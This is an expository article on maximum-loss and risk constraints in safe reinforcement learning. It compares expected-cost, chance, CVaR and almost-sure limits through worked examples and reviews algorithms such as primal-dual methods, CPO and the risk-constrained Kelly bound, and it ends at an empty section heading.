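# Maximum-Loss Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning Agents

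## Kinds of limit on an agent's losses

A maximum-loss constraint forbids an agent from losing more than a set amount on any run that is possible under its model of the world. The agent can be a robot, a trading program or any other system that acts step by step, and the loss can be money, damage or anything else worth limiting. Investment theory has included such constraints since the 1990s. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, mostly uses weaker limits on the average loss, the probability of a large loss, or the average of the worst outcomes. A plan can satisfy one of these limits and exceed another by a factor of ten.

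### Policies, paths, rewards and costs

The usual mathematical model of such an agent is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which may itself involve chance. One complete run of states, actions, gains and losses is a path (papers also write "trajectory", or "episode" if the run ends). A single policy can produce many different paths because chance enters at every step. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average total reward across these paths.

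Reward alone does not measure harm separately. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to assign each step a second number, the cost, and limit it. Cost is never negative here, so a good step cannot cancel a bad one. The loss on a path is its total cost unless a limit defines it differently.

A small example shows how the limits differ. An agent takes ten steps, each either slow or fast. A slow step gains 1 and never loses anything. A fast step gains 3 but has a 1% chance of losing 100, independent of earlier steps. Gains count as reward and losses as cost. Ten slow steps earn 10. Ten fast steps earn 30 and lose 10 on average, so their average net gain is 20, twice that of the slow plan.

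The mean does not show how skewed the losses are. About 90.4% of all-fast paths contain no loss, 9.1% contain exactly one, and 0.4% contain two or more. The worst path has a loss on every step, for a total loss of 1,000, and occurs with probability 1 in 10²⁰.

### Penalties and constraints

Designers can make an agent take account of cost with a penalty or a constraint. A penalty subtracts a multiple λ of the cost from the reward, and the agent maximises what remains. A constraint sets an upper limit on the cost, and the agent maximises reward among the policies that stay within that limit.

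In the example, a fast step is worth 3 − λ on average, because its mean cost is 1, and a slow step is worth 1. The agent therefore goes fast on every step if λ is below 2 and on none if λ is above 2. Suppose the designer sets λ = 2.5 to make the agent cautious. If the gain from a fast step later rises from 3 to 4, a fast step is worth 1.5 under the same penalty, and the agent goes fast on all ten steps. Its mean loss rises from 0 to 10 although the danger has not changed. A ceiling of 5 on the mean loss would still limit it to 5. The example illustrates a warning from Kushwaha and colleagues that a weighted sum of reward and cost needs tuning and does not guarantee that the agent meets any particular constraint. Many algorithms do, however, enforce a constraint by searching for a suitable λ.

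### Four limits on the same loss

Write C for the total cost on a path and d for the ceiling. Four limits are in common use:

- An expected-cost constraint requires E[C] ≤ d, where E is the average over all paths.
- A chance constraint requires P(C > d) ≤ δ: the loss may exceed the ceiling, but with probability at most δ.
- A CVaR constraint requires CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes.
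- A hard bound requires C ≤ d on every path the model allows. Papers write this as P(C ≤ d) = 1 and speak of an "almost-sure" or "probability-one" constraint. (In models with infinitely many outcomes, that wording ignores sets of paths whose combined probability is zero.)

With a ceiling of 100 and both δ and α at 5%, the all-fast plan gets two passes and two failures.

| Limit | Requirement | All-fast plan | Met? |
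|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | mean loss at most 100 | 10 | yes |
| Chance | loss above 100 on at most 5% of paths | 0.4% | yes |
| CVaR | mean of the worst 5% at most 100 | about 109 | no |
| Hard bound | loss at most 100 on every path | 1,000 on the worst path | no |

The chance constraint is sensitive to the ceiling d. Lowering d from 100 to 50 makes every path with at least one loss a breach, so the breach probability rises from 0.4% to 9.6%. The plan then fails at δ = 5%, though it would pass at δ = 10%.

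The figure of 109 is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. These include the 0.4% of paths with two or more losses, which average about 203. Paths with exactly one loss fill the remaining 4.6%, but they make up 9.1% of all paths, so only about half of them count toward the average. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives the general rule for splitting a block of equal outcomes in this way. Averaging over every path that has a loss would give 105, which is the mean of the worst 9.6%. The notation for CVaR is also easy to misread. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), which formulates both chance and CVaR constraints for reinforcement learning, uses α for the confidence level, so its CVaR at 0.95 is the average of the worst 5%.

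Some of these limits imply others. A policy that meets the hard bound at d meets the other three at the same d. A policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the expected-cost limit, and the chance limit with δ = α, because the average of the worst outcomes is at least as high as both the overall mean and the threshold where those outcomes begin. Rockafellar (2007) points out in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* that CVaR spans the range between the average and the worst case. Averaging over the worst 100% of outcomes gives the mean, which is 10 in the example, and shrinking the fraction towards zero raises CVaR to 1,000.

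Expected-cost and chance limits have no such ordering. With a ceiling of 50 and δ = 5%, the all-fast plan meets the expected-cost limit but breaks the chance limit, while a gamble with a 1% chance of losing a million breaks the expected-cost limit but meets the chance limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out a partial link between them, which is that the probability of at least one bad event cannot exceed the expected number of bad events. The all-fast plan has an expected 0.1 losses and a 9.6% chance of at least one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this principle to build a cost whose undiscounted expected total, if held at or below zero, guarantees the wanted probability limit. The converse does not hold. With δ at 9.8%, the all-fast plan satisfies the chance constraint but fails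 the expected-count version, which counts every loss on a path rather than only the first.

Rockafellar regards expected values as suited mainly to long-run operation, in which ups and downs can safely cancel, and asks who would be satisfied if a building's safety or a firm's solvency were assured only on average. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery is empty. Even if the car's average consumption per trip is within the battery's capacity, the driver is stranded on any trip that uses more.

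Two terms in the literature make it easy to confuse limits on expected cost with limits on the cost of every path. The first is "with high probability". *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy its method selects keeps its expected cost within d. The probability is over the randomness in learning, and the paper warns that the cost of an individual path may still exceed d. The second term is "hard". Kushwaha and colleagues use it for limits on expected cost that the agent may not trade away for reward, which is a much weaker requirement than a hard bound on every path.

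### Which loss the limit measures

The rule "the agent never loses more than 100" doesn't specify what counts as the loss. It could be the final total, the largest cost on any single step, the fall in wealth from its starting value, or the fall from its highest value so far. The last of these, as a fraction of the peak, is the drawdown, which Sanford Grossman and Zhongquan Zhou used to define an investment limit in 1993.

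Suppose the agent in the example starts with wealth of 1,000, goes fast throughout and suffers one loss, on the last step. Nine gains lift its wealth to 1,027, then the tenth step adds 3 and subtracts 100, leaving 930. The total cost and the largest single-step cost are both 100. Wealth is down 70 from the start, or 7%, and down 97 from its peak, a drawdown of 9.4%. If the loss comes on the first step instead, the agent still finishes with 930, but its wealth first drops to 903, so the largest fall from the start is 97. The largest fall from the start and the drawdown both depend on gains as well as costs, and on their order. They also make sense only if reward and cost share a unit, which is natural for money but much less natural for a robot whose reward is distance covered and whose cost is damage.

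In the example, gains are too small for the peak to be much higher than the starting value. If an agent instead doubles its wealth and then loses 40% of it, the agent is 20% above its starting value but in a 40% drawdown from its peak.

Which loss to limit and how strictly to limit it are separate decisions. For example, a limit on drawdown can apply to its expected value, to the probability that it exceeds a fifth, or to every path. A hard limit on one kind of loss can still allow a large loss of another kind. The all-fast plan satisfies a hard limit of 100 on the loss at each step but still allows the path that loses 1,000. Conversely, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy can stay within its total budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, so it adds a ceiling on each step's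 cost.

The appropriate limit depends on how the harm happens. Kushwaha and colleagues mention limits on the torque in a robot's joints. Exceeding the safe torque even once can ruin the hardware, so a per-step limit fits. A limit on the total suits battery use, because the charge runs down over a whole journey.

The seven formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues divide quite neatly along these lines. Three bound the expected total cost, the expected number of visits to unsafe states, or the expected cost at each step. One bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The other three must hold almost surely and limit total cost, each step's cost with a fixed ceiling, or each step's cost with a ceiling that changes over time. None of the seven limits drawdown. Wachi and colleagues expect almost-sure limits to bring more safety and usually less reward. They also show that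 an almost-sure limit on total cost is equivalent to a per-step limit whose ceiling is the cost the agent may still incur. If an agent with a total limit of 100 has already lost 100, its ceiling is zero on every later step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies almost-sure limits on both total and per-step cost and requires them to hold even during learning.

### Support: what the model treats as possible

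The support of a model is the set of outcomes that are possible under the model, however unlikely. In the example, the support for a fast step consists of two losses, 0 and 100. The support is the only part of the loss distribution that affects the hard bound.

If the chance of a loss on each fast step falls from 1% to 0.1%, the all-fast plan's mean loss falls from 10 to 1 and its probability of any loss drops to 1%. CVaR over the worst 5% falls from 109 to 20, which brings the plan within the CVaR limit of 100. The worst path still loses 1,000, so the hard bound of 100 still excludes the plan, and would do so even if the chance were one in a billion. If the chance were exactly zero, the worst-path loss would drop straight from 1,000 to zero, and the plan would be acceptable under any ceiling.

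Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. They consider an agent that may suffer at most a fixed number of units of damage on any path, and they calculate how much of that budget it must have left to safely take a given action in a given state. The calculation takes the worst next state that has any positive probability, adds the damage that may occur on the way there, and assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. In the ten-step example, a fast step needs a budget of 100, because a loss may follow but the agent can go slow afterwards, and a slow step needs none. Two models with the same possible transitions therefore give the same required budgets, even if they assign very different probabilities to those transitions.

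This makes the learning problem easier in one respect, because the agent is "detecting transitions rather than estimating them", as Castellano and colleagues put it. An agent that tries the fast action 299 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, and one is enough to show that the action can cause a loss, which is all that matters for the hard bound. The same trials give only a rough estimate of how likely a loss is. Three losses in 299 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 3%, which puts the all-fast plan's mean loss somewhere between 2 and 30.

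Rockafellar finds worst-case limits strongly attractive because they don't require probabilities. But they may leave few acceptable choices, or none. No building design, for instance, can guarantee survival in every conceivable earthquake. The agent in the example avoids this difficulty only because a slow action is always available. Applying a worst-case limit also still requires a way to determine the support. The sampling guarantee from Castellano and colleagues assumes that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability μ, and the number of trials it requires grows in proportion to 1/μ. A loss rarer than the assumed minimum can easily be missing from the sample, and the agent would then compute its hard bound as if that loss could not happen.

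## Limits and penalties on expected cost

Reinforcement learning with a limit on expected cost is a well-understood problem with a simple solution. The designer penalizes the agent for each unit of cost and adjusts the penalty until the average cost meets the limit.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more costs and a limit on the expected total of each. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject, though results on such models go back further. With a single cost, the problem is to

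maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, J_R(π) its average total reward, J_C(π) its average total cost and d the limit. Papers usually discount both totals: they multiply a reward or cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, which keeps the totals finite on endless paths. The ten-step example needs no discounting.

The Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective:

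L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc at each step, where r is the original reward and c is the cost. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of cost.

In the ten-step example with a limit of 5 on the mean loss, a fast step is again worth 3 − λ and a slow step 1, so the highest value of L is 30 − 5λ when λ is below 2 and 10 + 5λ when it is above. For every λ, this value is an upper bound on the reward that the limit permits, because the last term of L never lowers the score of a policy that meets the limit. The lowest bound is 20, at λ = 2. It is tight, because five fast and five slow steps earn exactly 20 with a mean loss of 5. Finding the lowest bound is called the dual problem, and strong duality holds when its answer equals the best reward that the limit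 permits.

### Tuning the multiplier

Primal-dual algorithms look for the right λ while they train the policy:

1. Run the current policy and average the total cost over the sampled paths.
2. Raise λ if the average is above the limit and lower it if the average is below, but never to less than zero. The change is a step size β times the gap between the average and the limit.
3. Improve the policy for the reward r − λc.
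4. Repeat.

With β = 0.3, exact averages and the best policy for each λ, the ten-step example runs as follows.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Mean loss | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | all fast | 10 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | all fast | 10 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | all slow | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | all fast | 10 | 3.0 |

From the second round on, the two policies alternate. Their mean loss averages 5 and their reward averages 20, which is the optimum. But a designer who stops the run and keeps the latest policy gets either twice the permitted loss or none. A smaller step size reduces the swings in λ but does not solve the problem, because the agent is indifferent between fast and slow only when λ is exactly 2. Practical algorithms usually take a small policy step in each round instead of solving for the best policy. This smooths the jumps, but the mean cost can still oscillate around the limit.

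A fixed penalty uses the same modified reward, with a λ that the designer chooses in advance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe it as the special case in which the multiplier's step size is zero. They replicated a neural-network pruning experiment in which the target was to remove half the parameters. A search over fixed penalties needed seven full training runs to get within a percentage point of that target, while a constrained method can do it in one.

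Fixed penalties can be just as hard to set in reinforcement learning. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot's cost was very high, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits improve accountability, because raising a limit from 5 to 8 visibly relaxes a requirement, while lowering a penalty coefficient can have the same effect and pass for routine tuning. They accept fixed penalties for soft preferences, where no particular level of cost is mandatory. They concede that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new data, which is a problem for tuned multipliers too.

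### Why expected cost is convenient

The agent needs no memory of its past losses. Costs add up step by step in the penalised reward, so a past loss lowers the score of every continuation equally and doesn't change which action is best. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) notes that a constrained Markov decision process therefore has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. This keeps the policy simple to learn, but an agent that has just lost 100 on the first step then acts exactly as it would in the same state if it had lost nothing.

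Small problems with a known model reduce to linear programs, which standard software solves exactly. The program optimises how often the agent takes each action in each state, rather than optimising the policy directly. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies, and so are the equations that keep them consistent with the transition probabilities. In the ten-step example, let f be the expected number of fast steps. The program maximises 3f + (10 − f) subject to f ≤ 5, which gives f = 5. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) extends the linear-programming and Lagrangian approach to models with a countably infinite number of states.

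The same linearity explains why strong duality holds even though reward is not a concave function of the policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this for bounded rewards and costs, provided some policy stays strictly below every cost limit (Slater's condition). For any weighted average of two policies' action frequencies, some third policy has exactly those frequencies, so its expected reward and cost are the same weighted averages of theirs. The curve of best reward against permitted cost is therefore concave, and at any limit a line of some slope λ touches the curve without passing below it.

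Since costs are never negative, a mean cost of zero means zero cost on every path, except for a set of paths with probability zero. An expected-cost constraint is therefore as strict as a hard bound only when the limit is d = 0. The theorem does not cover this case, because Slater's condition requires a policy whose mean cost is strictly below the limit, and no policy can have a mean cost below zero. Duality may still hold at d = 0, as it does in the ten-step example.

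In practice, policies are neural networks that can represent only a limited range of behaviour. Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap then grows in proportion to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ, which multiplies the error by 100 when γ is 0.99. They tested this on a grid where an agent could reach its goal over a safe bridge or a shorter, unsafe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they computed the best path exactly for each λ, and shrank more slowly when they took a single learning step per round. With a very coarse policy, the agent could not learn the task. They also caution that common policy networks output only the mean, and perhaps the variance, of the action. Such a network cannot represent, for example, a 5% chance of turning sharply left and a 95% chance of turning sharply right.

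The mean also uses data more efficiently than an average over the worst 5% of paths. Every sampled path counts equally towards the mean, including paths without a loss, while the worst-5% average uses only a twentieth of them. A thousand all-fast paths give an estimated mean loss of 10, with a standard error of about 1. The estimate is less reliable when losses are rare and large. If each fast step instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000, the mean would still be 10, but a thousand paths would contain no loss 37% of the time. The estimate would then be zero, and the algorithm would lower λ.

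### Equal means and randomised policies

The multiplier λ responds only to the mean loss. A policy that loses 5 on every path and one that loses 5,000 on one path in a thousand and nothing on the rest both have a mean loss of 5, so they receive the same penalty at any λ.

The ten-step example shows the same thing less drastically. An agent can average five fast steps by taking exactly five on every path, or by tossing a coin at the start and then going fast throughout or slow throughout. Both plans earn 20 and lose 5 on average. Two or more losses occur on about 0.1% of paths under the first plan and 0.2% under the second. The worst path loses 500 under the first plan and 1,000 under the second. Both plans have f = 5 in the linear program.

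Sometimes the best policy has to randomise. Suppose a delivery robot makes one choice per trip, with a limit of 5 on mean cost:

| Choice | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detour every time | 10 | 0 |
| Shortcut every time | 30 | 100 |
| Shortcut on 5% of trips, at random | 11 on average | 5 on average |

The detour is the only fixed choice that meets the limit, but the random mixture is better and has an expected cost exactly at the limit. Under the mixture, one trip in twenty costs 100, twenty times the limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires criticise the framework for allowing an optimal policy to combine rare catastrophic behaviour with excessive caution the rest of the time. In one of their navigation tests, a standard agent with a limit on expected cost kept its mean cost below 25 but exceeded 25 in 29% of episodes.

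No fixed penalty makes the 5% mixture the only optimal policy. The robot always takes the shortcut if λ is below 0.2 and always takes the detour if λ is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, every mixture has the same penalised value, including those that break the limit. Strong duality still holds, since the optimal value of the dual problem is 11, the same as the reward of the best permitted mixture. If the robot could not randomise, its best permitted reward would be 10, leaving a duality gap of 1.

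An ordinary Markov decision process never requires randomisation, because some policy without randomness is the best from every starting state, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. Adding limits can make randomisation necessary, but only a small amount. In *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Ross (1989) proved for a class of finite models with long-run average costs that the amount of randomisation need not exceed the number of constraints. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a similar result for discounted costs: with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. With one limit, then, the agent needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state. Even this can be harmful, because all the danger in the delivery example is in that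 one state.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) examines how this affects primal-dual training. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It cannot stay at the base for two steps in a row. Choosing between the available actions with equal probability is optimal and gives each place a third of the time. Yet no weighting of the three goals makes this policy score higher than all others, and the primal-dual updates do not converge to it.

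Their remedy is to keep updating λ after training and to let the policy observe its current value. The agent then switches between behaviours, as in the table of rounds above. They prove that its time averages over an endless run meet the requirements with probability one, and that its reward comes within a margin of the optimum that shrinks with the step size. Unlike a hard bound on total cost, the probability-one guarantee does not limit the loss over any finite stretch.

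A limit on the mean also allows safe paths to offset dangerous ones. Suppose half of all paths lead to a safe place, and half to a place where one profitable action always costs 10. Under a limit of 5, the agent may take that action whenever it can. Once it reaches the dangerous place, however, its remaining plan has a mean cost of 10, so if it planned again from there under the same limit, it would have to choose differently. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy can conflict in this way with Bellman's principle, under which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any state the agent reaches. The conflict disappears if the constraint applies to each sample path instead of to the expectation.

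### Constrained Policy Optimization

Primal-dual methods are meant to meet the limit at the end of training, but intermediate policies may break it. These violations matter a great deal when a robot learns in a factory, though little in a simulator. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy within the limit or close to it.

CPO computes a new multiplier in each round by solving a small optimization problem, instead of carrying one over from the previous round. It samples paths from the current policy and estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then looks for the change that most improves reward while keeping the predicted mean cost within d and the new policy within a "trust region" around the old one, where the predictions are reasonably accurate. The algorithm shortens the step if the sampled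 estimates show a violation. If no step in the trust region can satisfy the cost limit, it ignores reward for that round and only reduces cost.

The guarantee is approximate even in theory. If κ is the size of the trust region, the new policy's mean cost can be as high as

d + √(2κ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old one. With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140. For a limit of 25 that is a very loose ceiling.

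CPO did much better than this worst case in the original experiments, which used a simulated point mass, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. In the simplest tasks, its mean cost followed the limit almost exactly. The primal-dual baseline usually met the limit by the end of training but exceeded it earlier. With this baseline, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around round 350, when its cost spiked because λ could not rise fast enough. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could substantially reduce reward. In most tasks, Achiam and colleagues also gave CPO a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. Without the margin, CPO still came close to the limit.

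### Instability near the limit

The late rise in λ is a general weakness of primal-dual methods. The multiplier is too small when a violation begins, and once it has grown enough, it tends to overshoot and make the agent too cautious. Recent algorithms are designed to damp this cycle.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose IP3O, which replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty function of the gap between mean cost and the limit. The penalty rises linearly above the limit. Below the limit, it becomes a small bonus that levels off as cost falls, so the agent has a reason to keep its mean cost somewhat below the limit but little reason to reduce it much further. A shape parameter sets the maximum bonus, and a penalty factor scales the whole function.

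Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that IP3O has the same solution as the constrained problem if the penalty factor is at least the optimal multiplier. The ten-step example, where the optimal multiplier is 2, suggests that this is not quite exact. With a penalty factor of 3 and a shape parameter of 0.5, the bonus lowers the best policy's mean loss from 5 to about 4.8 and its reward from 20 to 19.6. Raising the shape parameter to 5 lowers the mean loss to about 3. Both errors make the agent safer than the constraint requires. A penalty factor below 2 would make the agent go fast on every step, so the designer still needs a rough idea of the optimal multiplier.

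Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with eight other constrained methods, including CPO and a primal-dual algorithm, using a cost limit of 25. IP3O had the lowest overall violations in two sets of tasks, one with speed limits for simulated robots and one with navigation near boundaries and obstacles. In Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks, its violations were slightly above the best competitor's. The researchers had set the shape parameter to only 0.1 for these tasks, and the learned policies often exceeded the limit while earning more reward. Separate tests on two running robots showed the same trade-off between reward and compliance. A value of 0.1 led to frequent violations, 0.5 gave the best compliance at a reasonable reward, and higher values added little.

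*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps the multiplier but adds a temporary correction whenever the mean cost is above the limit. The correction takes effect at once, without waiting for λ to adjust. To avoid overshooting, it is weaker where changes to the policy have a larger effect on cost. CSPO finished with an average cost below the limit of 25 on all nine Safety Gymnasium tasks tested. A standard primal-dual method finished above the limit on four of them, by 0.5 to 5.5, and CPO finished at 28.1 on a hopping robot and 33.3 on a task in which a car must press buttons. CSPO did not always get the highest reward. On the HalfCheetah running task, a competing method got about 2,870 to CSPO's 2,010 and also stayed within the limit.

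CSPO shortens violations during training but does not prevent them. On three of the running tasks, the mean cost took about two to four rounds of training to fall back below the limit when it responded weakly to policy changes, and five to seven when it responded strongly.

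## Limits on the probability of a large loss

Unlike a limit on the mean, a chance constraint can distinguish between two policies with the same mean loss. Suppose one policy loses 5 on every path, and another loses 5,000 on one path in a thousand and nothing on the rest. Both have a mean loss of 5, but only the second ever exceeds a threshold of 100, which it does on 0.1% of paths.

### Value at risk

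The chance constraint P(C > d) ≤ δ limits the probability that the loss C exceeds a given threshold d. For a given probability δ, value at risk, a standard measure in finance, is the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most δ. Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that requiring value at risk to be at most d is the same as imposing the chance constraint.

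In the ten-step example, the all-fast plan loses more than 0 with probability 9.6% and more than 100 with probability 0.4%. Its value at risk is therefore 0 at the 10% level, 100 at the 5% level and 200 at the 0.1% level, so the figure is hard to interpret without its level.

### Per-step and joint limits

A per-step limit caps the probability of an unsafe event at each step separately, while a joint limit caps the probability of at least one unsafe event anywhere on the path. Designers usually want the joint limit, but Wachi and colleagues describe problems with this limit as quite challenging to solve directly.

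Under the union bound, or Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of 100 steps is allowed a 1% probability of a large loss, the sum is 100%, so the per-step limit does not cap the probability of a large loss over the whole path. The actual probability depends on how large losses at different steps are related.

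| Relation between unsafe events | Chance of at least one in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| They all happen together or not at all | 1% |
| They are independent | 63% |
| At most one can happen on any path | 100% |

A designer can also use the bound in reverse, limiting the probability of an unsafe event to 0.01% at each of 100 steps to guarantee at most 1% overall. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) divides the allowed probability equally among the steps. If the events are independent, the joint probability is 0.995%, close to the 1% allowed. But if a robot's map is either right or wrong for the whole run, so that unsafe events all occur together, the joint probability is only 0.01%, a hundredth of what the designer allowed. An optimiser can give dangerous steps a larger share, but *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via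 Sample Average Approximation* (2023) notes that this method is still conservative because it neglects correlations.

### The risk-constrained Kelly bound

The union bound is useless over an unlimited number of steps, because any fixed probability allowed per step eventually adds up to more than 100%. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) avoids this sum for a bettor who plays the same game repeatedly. It gives a condition on the returns of one round that bounds the probability of wealth ever falling below a given level.

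The bettor starts with wealth 1, stakes fixed fractions of current wealth in every round and keeps the rest in cash. Let R be the factor by which a round multiplies wealth. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly proposed in 1956, chooses the fractions that maximise the average of log R, and so the long-run growth rate. Wealth can fall a long way before it grows. To keep the probability of ever falling below a level a under δ, the bettor adds the condition

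E[R^(−k)] ≤ 1, where k = log δ / log a.

The proof comes down to four steps:

1. Give each level of wealth W the score W^(−k). The score starts at 1 and rises as wealth falls.
2. Each round multiplies the score by R^(−k). This factor averages at most 1 and is independent of the past, so the score does not rise on average.
3. Stop the game if wealth ever drops below a. The score at that moment is more than a^(−k), which equals 1/δ.
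4. The average score over all paths is still at most 1. If a fraction δ or more of the paths had stopped, their scores alone would lift the average above 1. The probability of stopping is therefore less than δ.

Limiting the probability directly is a hard optimisation problem, but this condition is convex in the fractions, so standard software can maximise growth subject to it. However, the condition also excludes some bets that would have met the original limit.

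If the probability of ever losing 30% of starting wealth is limited to 10%, a is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and k is about 6.46. With the same k, the probability of ever falling below any other fraction x of starting wealth is less than x^k. For a loss of 50%, this bound is 0.5^6.46, or about 1.1%. For a loss of 90%, it is about one in 2.9 million.

For an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the Kelly rule stakes 20% of wealth, and growth is about 2.0% per round. When the chance of ever losing 30% is limited to 10%, the stake falls to about 5.4% and growth to 0.9%. With the full Kelly stake, the condition holds only up to k = 1, so it guarantees only that the chance of ever losing 30% is below 70%.

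Busseti and colleagues tested the bound on a game with 19 risky bets and 100 possible outcomes, simulating 10,000 paths of 100 rounds each. With the Kelly bets, wealth fell below 70% of its starting value on about 40% of paths. With the constrained bets, this happened on 7.3% of paths, within the guaranteed limit of 10%. The constrained bets grew wealth at a rate of 0.043 per round, compared with 0.062 for the Kelly bets. Relaxing k to 5.5 raised the simulated risk to 9.9% and growth to 0.047. Scaling down the Kelly bets until they met the same 10% limit gave growth of about 0.035. In a second game, with a continuous distribution of returns, scaling down did essentially as well as the constrained bets. The simulations ended after 100 rounds, whereas the bound has no time limit, so they may slightly overstate how loose the bound is.

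The guarantee covers falls from starting wealth, although the paper calls them drawdowns. If wealth doubles and then drops by 60%, it is 20% below the start and within the limit, but 60% below its peak. No similar guarantee is possible for falls from the peak if the bettor keeps staking the same fractions forever on bets that can lose, because a losing streak long enough to cause a 30% fall from the peak will eventually occur with probability one.

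The proof also assumes that rounds are independent and have a known distribution. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) calls knowledge of the true probabilities the most limiting assumption for applying such strategies to sports betting. In the even-money example, if the true chance of winning is 55% instead of 60%, the 5.4% stake guarantees only that the chance of losing 30% is below about 38%.

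### Why the probability of violation is hard to optimise

The probability of a large loss is much harder to control for a reinforcement learning agent than for the bettor, because the agent moves through different states and can change its behaviour after a loss, while the bettor repeats one fixed decision.

The probability that total cost exceeds d can't be calculated by adding up a separate term for each step, because whether a loss of 100 on the last step breaks the limit depends on the agent's earlier losses. The linear program for expected cost therefore can't enforce this limit. It treats taking exactly five fast steps as equivalent to tossing a coin between all fast and all slow, although the second plan exceeds a ceiling of 100 about twice as often. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) describes the joint constraint as generally nonconvex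 and intractable, and reports that earlier methods usually constrained the union bound instead.

One remedy is to track the budget, the loss the agent may still incur. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) work backwards from the end of the path to compute the probability of violation for every combination of state, time and remaining budget. Suppose the limit is 100 and two fast steps remain. An agent that has lost nothing breaks the limit only if both steps go wrong, which has a probability of 0.01%. An agent that has already lost 100 breaks it if either step goes wrong, which has a probability of 1.99%. Lu and Yi round budgets down and losses up to err on the side of safety. Their guarantee for the learned policy assumes that a solver can find a near-optimal policy from these tables, which may itself be slow.

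One test of the method used a battery in a standard 14-node model of a power grid. The chance constraint allowed the total overload to exceed 0.3 on at most 15% of paths. The expected-cost method used for comparison limited the mean total overload to 0.045, which is 15% of 0.3. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative cost C reaches d with probability at most E[C]/d, so this limit also guarantees the chance constraint. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the chance-constrained method found the best policy in all 60 trials, while the expected-cost method returned no policy at any tested sample size up to 10,000. However, the chance-constrained policy's return of 4.464 was only slightly higher than the 4.455 of the best policy under the expected-cost limit.

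Tables of this kind suit small problems. In larger ones, the agent has to estimate the probability from sampled paths, and the obvious estimate is the share of paths that exceed the limit. With 1,000 paths and a true probability of 2%, about 20 paths exceed the limit, and the standard error is over a fifth of the estimate. At 0.1%, the expected number is one path, and the standard error is about as large as the estimate. A path that loses 99 under a limit of 100 also counts the same as one that loses nothing, so training gets no signal from near misses.

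### Cantelli's inequality as a surrogate

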